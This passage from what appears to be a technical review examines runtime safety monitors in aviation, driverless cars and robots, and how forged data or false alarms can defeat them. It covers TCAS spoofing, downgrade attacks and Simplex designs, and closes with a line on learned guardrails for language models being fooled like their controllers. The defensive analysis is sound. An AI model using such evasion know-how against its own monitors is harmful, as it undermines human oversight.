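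The loss of Volvo's system probably mattered more than the one-second delay. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements and found that its system would have prevented the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo was testing its own system and assumed perfect sensors, so the results may be optimistic. Removing only the delay would have achieved less, because Uber also limited how quickly the braking force could build up. A rough calculation suggests that increasing the force at that maximum rate for the full 1.2 seconds would have slowed the car by only about 8 miles an hour.

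The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor management of safety risks as a contributing factor. Uber had relied on the operator as the main protection in an emergency. A few months earlier, it had cut each car's crew from two people to one, which allowed it to test more cars.

After the crash, Uber gradually shortened and then removed the suppression period. It also worked with Volvo to fix the radar problem, so that Volvo's emergency braking stayed on. Uber reported no increase in needless hard braking, but it had lowered its top testing speed from 45 miles an hour to 25. The original suppression period may therefore have been unnecessary, at least at low speeds.

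This case shows that fear of false alarms can lead a company to hold back emergency braking. No attacker was involved, so it does not show that an attacker could cause this. None of the studies described here deliberately set off false alarms in a monitor on a learned controller and then measured whether people disabled it or raised its threshold. For these monitors, the fifth condition is plausible but untested.

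### Monitors that do not tire

Learned controllers may be less vulnerable here than airliners. An automatic monitor with fixed settings responds to the tenth false obstacle as it did to the first. The simulator pilots turned TCAS down within a single flight, whereas a company would normally have to notice a pattern, agree on a change to the monitor and test it. An attacker might therefore have to keep up the false alarms for weeks, which would increase the chance of getting caught.

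Aviation has partly moved towards automatic responses. Airbus offers one function that helps crews fly RAs correctly and another that reduces the number of RAs in busy airspace. When Pritchett and Fleming tested an automatic response, full compliance rose, but compliance became much worse for RAs that required a climb through the other aircraft's altitude. Automation can therefore remove hesitation, but it isn't better in every case. It also makes the effect of a false RA more dependable, since the aircraft will manoeuvre every time.

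A company can also compare records from many machines. If 20 delivery robots all stop at the same street corner for obstacles that aren't there, the company can detect the pattern much more easily than one robot or one pilot could. Aviation already has some of this data. Aircraft report their RAs and TCAS mode to ground radar, so if several crews near one airport suddenly switched to TAs only, the change would be visible in those reports. The Washington investigators used RA messages to reconstruct the false alerts there, but only afterwards.

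Records help only if somebody considers the possibility of an attack. An engineer who doesn't will take a long list of stops with no obstacle present as proof that the monitor is too sensitive. If the company has kept only the monitor's decisions and not the sensor readings behind them, it may be impossible to tell a forged obstacle from an ordinary error, and the engineer may raise the threshold in response to stops the attacker caused.

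## Defences that keep the safety net working

An engineer who sees too many needless stops has options besides raising the monitor's threshold. Designers can make false data harder to send or easier to detect, and limit the harm when some gets through. Each defence has a drawback, and in aviation the main one is often the risk of ignoring a real aircraft.

### Signing the broadcasts

Authentication lets a receiver check who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it. ADS-B has no authentication. *ADS-B Authentication* (Moskowitz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding it by attaching a 28-bit code to each broadcast.

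The aircraft calculates the code from the message and a secret key, and releases the key a short time later. A receiver stores the message until the key arrives, then recalculates the code and compares it with the one it received. A forger can receive the key too, but by then the aircraft is using the next one. A random guess at the code would be right about once in 268 million attempts.

Each key is mathematically linked to the earlier ones, so a receiver can tell that a series of messages came from the same sender. To prove its identity, the aircraft also signs a key from time to time, using a certificate from a system that national authorities manage.

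The extra data has to fit on a radio channel that is close to saturation in some parts of the world. The proposal relies on phase overlay, which adds a second layer of data to the same transmission and roughly triples its capacity. According to SESAR JU's *Phase Overlay for ADS-B*, a note from a European partnership for air traffic research, phase overlay is a new and optional feature of the latest standards.

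The proposal builds on *CABBA* (2025), which found that no earlier cryptographic scheme fully met the need to save bandwidth and work with existing equipment. SeRo Systems, an aviation surveillance company, likewise concluded that compatibility requirements rule out most cryptographic solutions for ADS-B. The 2026 document is an individual draft, not a standard, and expires in February 2027 unless renewed.

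The scheme would not stop the laboratory attack on TCAS II even if every aircraft adopted it, because that attack used forged replies rather than forged broadcasts. The scheme would mainly benefit drones and other systems that base their decisions on broadcasts.

Waiting for the key also takes time. *TBRD* (2025) applies the same technique to Remote ID, the broadcast drones use to identify themselves. Its receivers hold each message for one key interval, which is one second in the worked example. An airliner's crew usually have at least 15 seconds between a resolution advisory (RA) and the closest approach, so a one-second delay may be acceptable. A car travelling at 20 metres a second would cover 20 metres in that time, and its monitor might have to start slowing it before the message could be verified.

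### Why old equipment delays authentication

Smith and colleagues point out that adding cryptography to collision avoidance would require a new design, new standards and new certification. It could also leave two aircraft on a collision course unable to coordinate their manoeuvres if they failed to verify each other's messages and the system allowed no fallback.

TCAS II also has to respond to any aircraft that might be nearby, including one with a decades-old transponder. Since it must accept every correctly addressed message, a forger can avoid authentication by pretending to be an aircraft without it. Security researchers call this a downgrade attack. Longo and colleagues warn that collision avoidance is especially exposed to such attacks because its designers prefer false alarms to missed advisories.

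At Washington, TCAS II classified the false aircraft as one with an older type of transponder, so signatures on modern messages would have made no difference. Even if 99 per cent of aircraft signed their messages, a forger could imitate the remaining 1 per cent. Authentication gives full protection only if the system ignores all unsigned messages, but it would then also ignore real aircraft without the new equipment.

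A gradual change may still be possible. Longo and colleagues report discussions about adding data to every transponder message in a way that existing equipment would tolerate, and this data could include authentication codes. However, the old messages would have to remain valid for years, and the weakness would persist during that time.

### What a signature cannot prove

A valid signature shows who sent a message, but the message may still be false. If someone spoofs an aircraft's satellite navigation, the aircraft will broadcast a false position and sign it correctly. *Toward Realization of Low-Altitude Economy Networks* (2025), a survey of networks for drones and other low-flying aircraft, warns that encryption and authentication alone cannot fully prevent the injection of false data.

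The survey also describes multilateration, which can check the position reported in a broadcast. Several ground receivers record when the same signal arrives, and a central computer uses the differences to calculate where it came from. If the calculated position is far from the reported one, either the sender is lying or its navigation has failed. The method works only where enough receivers are in range.

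Authentication helps a runtime monitor if an attacker can reach the path between the sensor and the monitor, but it doesn't help against a scene staged in front of the sensor.

### Checking the signal against physics

An airliner could also compare the information in a reply with how the signal arrives, for example by measuring its vertical angle. The false aircraft at Washington appeared about 750 feet above the airliners and typically 0.2 nautical miles away, so signals from a real aircraft there would have arrived from about 38 degrees above the horizontal. Signals from a ground transmitter would have arrived from below.

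The check needs a precise antenna, because at three nautical miles the same height difference corresponds to an angle of only about 2 degrees. TCAS II's horizontal measurement can be wrong by up to 27 degrees. A vertical measurement that coarse would be useful at close range but nearly useless farther out.

A second check uses the Doppler effect, the change in a signal's frequency when the sender and receiver move towards or away from each other. The size of the change gives the closing speed, which should match the rate at which the measured distance shrinks. A forger would then have to imitate the false aircraft's motion as well as its position. However, the change is small, about one part in six million at a closing speed of 100 knots, so the receiver would need to know the sender's original frequency at least that precisely.

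Longo and colleagues consider these two checks the most viable defences because an airline could install them on one aircraft at a time, without changing the messages or waiting for anyone else. They proposed the checks but did not test them, and they describe finding a practical countermeasure as an open problem. They also mention distance-bounding protocols, which are designed to stop a sender from appearing closer than it is. These protocols would require changes on both aircraft, so old equipment would again be a problem.

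Ghazanfari and colleagues caution that checks comparing signals across several receivers depend heavily on where the receivers are and which sensors are available.

### Warning the crew without discarding the intruder

If a filter rejected any intruder that looked forged, and was wrong about 1 per cent of real ones, it would have suppressed about 13 of the 1,256 RAs that EUROCONTROL's analysts recorded. This would have happened even without any forged messages in that time, and nobody could have told beforehand which of the 13 would matter.

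Smith and colleagues advise against discarding anomalous data. They suggest looking for intruders that jump from place to place or climb impossibly fast. In their simulations, the false aircraft also tended to stay in a cluster above the attacker, which an aeroplane would not normally do. A helicopter might, which is one reason not to reject such a track automatically.

They would instead show the crew that an intruder looks suspicious and leave the resolution advisory (RA) in force. This requires changing the equipment, because the transponder currently decodes each message and passes on little information about the signal itself. Signal strength, timing and direction would all help to identify a forgery.

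The warning would be more useful if crews had instructions for it. They have five seconds to respond to an RA, which is too short to weigh evidence, and a label such as "suspicious" might make some hesitate over a real threat. Afterwards, the same label could help them decide whether to leave the system in its normal mode and what to tell the controller. Longo and colleagues also recommend preparing pilots and controllers for an attack, which would cost far less than new equipment.

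### Locating the transmitter

Finding the source cannot prevent the first false RAs, but it could shorten an attack. The method that Longo and colleagues applied to the Washington alerts uses messages that aircraft already broadcast during an RA, so airlines would not have to install anything.

They tested the method in 300,000 simulated trials, each with two to ten affected aircraft and one stationary transmitter. The median error was 855 metres for the most plausible type of attack, 332 metres for a version that falsified distance less, and 1,205 metres for one that falsified it more. Each calculation took 7.4 seconds on average. At Washington, where the alerts lasted for three hours, the second aircraft received its RA within 40 minutes of the first, so the method could have produced a rough location within an hour.

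The method works automatically only when the intruder appears to have an older transponder. If it appears to have a modern one, the RA message includes its identity but not its distance or direction. Controllers could ask pilots to read these from the cockpit display, but the crew would already be busy. Longo and colleagues propose new broadcasts that would include the intruder's position for every RA and traffic advisory (TA). The ADS-B standard has five unused message types that could carry them.

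Dedicated ground receivers could do better. Longo and colleagues cite a system that located forged ADS-B transmissions to within about 145 metres, but only where suitable receivers were in place. Smith and colleagues estimate that an attacker could operate from anywhere within about 3,000 square kilometres near an airport, and covering that whole area would be extremely expensive. They suggest using simulations to decide where receivers are most needed. In a small demonstration, they simulated 100 flights near Frankfurt with the attacker at each of 36 positions, and found that some areas posed a greater risk than others.

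### Choosing sensors for a monitor

The company that builds a delivery robot or driverless car can choose which sensors its monitor reads. Requiring radar and lidar to agree before the machine stops makes forgery harder, but the machine may miss a real obstacle, as with drones. Enough trusted channels would avoid this trade-off.

Protecting against an adversary can also require a larger safety margin. Tan and colleagues' filter, for example, turned their drone back 1.5 metres early. Such a margin may matter little in an open field but be unacceptable in a narrow corridor.

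When only one of a car's sensors reports an obstacle, the car could slow down instead of stopping immediately, then brake fully if a second sensor confirms the obstacle. It would have to slow enough that it could still stop if the confirmation came late.

### Slowing down before stopping

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, tested a graded response on simulated cars. Their design extends Perception Simplex, an earlier system in which a simple lidar program checks whether the learned software has missed an obstacle. Engineers can prove that the simple program will detect any obstacle that satisfies

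y ≥ kx + b

where x is the obstacle's distance, y is its height, and k and b depend on the sensor and the program's settings. A distant obstacle has to be taller to guarantee detection, which limits the speed at which the car can be sure of stopping in time.

Perception Simplex can respond only with a full stop. It also has no information about lanes, so it may stop for an object that the car would have passed safely. In Synergistic Simplex, when the monitor finds a missed obstacle, it first sends the location to the learned planner and requests a new plan. It overrides the planner only if the new plan is also unsafe. The monitor also uses the lane boundaries that the learned software detects. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for one in the next lane, and ignores those farther to the side.

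The researchers tested the lane information in one simulator, with ten runs for each combination in the table.

| System | Obstacle in the car's own lane | Obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned software alone | Collided in every run | Completed every run |
| Perception Simplex | Stopped safely in every run | Completed 1 run in 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex, lane information only | Stopped safely in every run | Completed 7 runs in 10 |

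They tested replanning separately, in another simulator, because the learned software in the first could not accept new constraints. With an obstacle in its lane, the car completed 29 of 39 runs. In those runs, the planner began changing lanes before the car was close enough to need emergency braking.

These tests involved faults, not an adversary. The researchers created the faults by recording the learned software's commands on an empty road and replaying them with an obstacle present. The obstacles were real and stationary, and the researchers assumed that every sensor worked correctly. The improvement from one completed run to seven therefore reflects fewer needless stops for real objects. A forged obstacle in the car's lane would still make it brake unless the planner found a safe way around.

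Graded responses should make some false interventions milder, but the lane information gives the monitor a new source of error. Bansal and colleagues calculate the risk when the learned software gets both the lanes and the obstacles wrong. Let f₁ be the probability that the lane error directly causes a failure, f₂ the probability that the missed obstacle causes one if the monitor doesn't catch it, and f₃ the probability that the lane error misleads the monitor.

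| System | Probability of failure when both are wrong | Example with f₁ = 0.2, f₂ = 0.5, f₃ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned software alone | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | 0.60 |
| Perception Simplex | f₁ | 0.20 |
| Synergistic Simplex | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ | 0.36 |

The example's values are invented, but any probabilities give the same order, apart from ties. Synergistic Simplex trades a higher risk in this case for fewer needless stops.

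The proof allows the monitor to use a learned function only if that function and the obstacle detector do not depend on each other. Lane detection meets this condition because neither it nor the obstacle detector uses the other's output. Both can still use the same camera and lidar data. Sharing data may be acceptable for software faults, but an attacker who deceives a shared sensor could cause errors in both functions at once.

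### Handing control back

After a false intervention, the monitor has to decide when the learned controller may resume. In early versions of Simplex, the controller stayed disabled until a person switched it back on. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) developed two rules for returning control automatically in *Neural Simplex Architecture*. One simulates the next several steps and returns control if no new override would occur. The other waits until the machine is far from the point where the monitor would intervene.

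They used the second rule for a small simulated rover with a top speed of 0.8 metres a second. The monitor takes over if the rover is moving at full speed and is about to come within 0.41 metres of an obstacle. That distance consists of 0.2 metres for braking, 0.2 metres of required clearance and 0.01 metres to allow for gaps between the sensors' lines of sight. The monitor returns control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. The extra 0.4 metres, which the rover can travel in five time steps, prevents control from switching rapidly back and forth.

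Black-Box Simplex has a simpler rule. Mehmood and colleagues explain that its decision module returns control to the learned controller as soon as it accepts a new plan that begins with that controller's own command, even if it rejected the previous plan. If a forged obstacle disappears from the data, the machine can resume at the next check. A rule that requires a wider margin generally keeps the machine in fallback longer, but it protects better if the obstacle was real and the sensor has briefly lost it.

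Neural Simplex also retrains the learned controller while the fallback is running, giving a large penalty to the action that caused the override. In tests of a rover from 1,000 starting positions, the number of runs in which the learned controller would have triggered an override fell from 100 to 8 after about 71,000 updates. The number in which it reached its target rose from 865 to 970.

Phan and colleagues assumed that the controllers receive the machine's true state, and they tested only ordinary controller errors. If the obstacle was forged, the controller's action was safe, and retraining would teach the controller to avoid it. This effect could outlast the attack, just as a pilot may leave TCAS II in a reduced mode afterwards. It would be safer to store the sensor data from each override and retrain only after checking that the danger was real, although the controller would then improve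 more slowly.

### New monitors and worldwide standards

Many of these defences are easier to add to a new monitor than to existing aviation systems. A company that controls every robot in a warehouse can require signed messages from the first day, reject unsigned ones, and update the whole fleet at once. It can also keep the raw sensor data and change the handover rule after an incident. None of this requires agreement between airlines, manufacturers and national authorities. The advantage disappears when the machine has to work with equipment the company does not control. A new delivery drone that uses ADS-B to detect aircraft still receives the same unsigned broadcasts as everyone else.

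Learned perception makes other defences harder. Physics relates an aircraft's distance, altitude and closing speed, so a receiver can check them against each other. A monitor has no comparable equation for deciding whether a patch of pixels shows a pedestrian or a picture of one. A simple lidar program doesn't need to make that distinction because it detects only that something is there, but it then has to treat a harmless object in the lane like a dangerous one.

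If the monitor relies on learned software, an input that fools the main controller may fool the monitor too. Bansal and colleagues note that safety certification standards prohibit unverifiable learned information in the safety layer, and their own design permits it only under strict conditions. The problem is harder to avoid in language-model guardrails, because the part that judges whether a text is dangerous is often a learned model itself.
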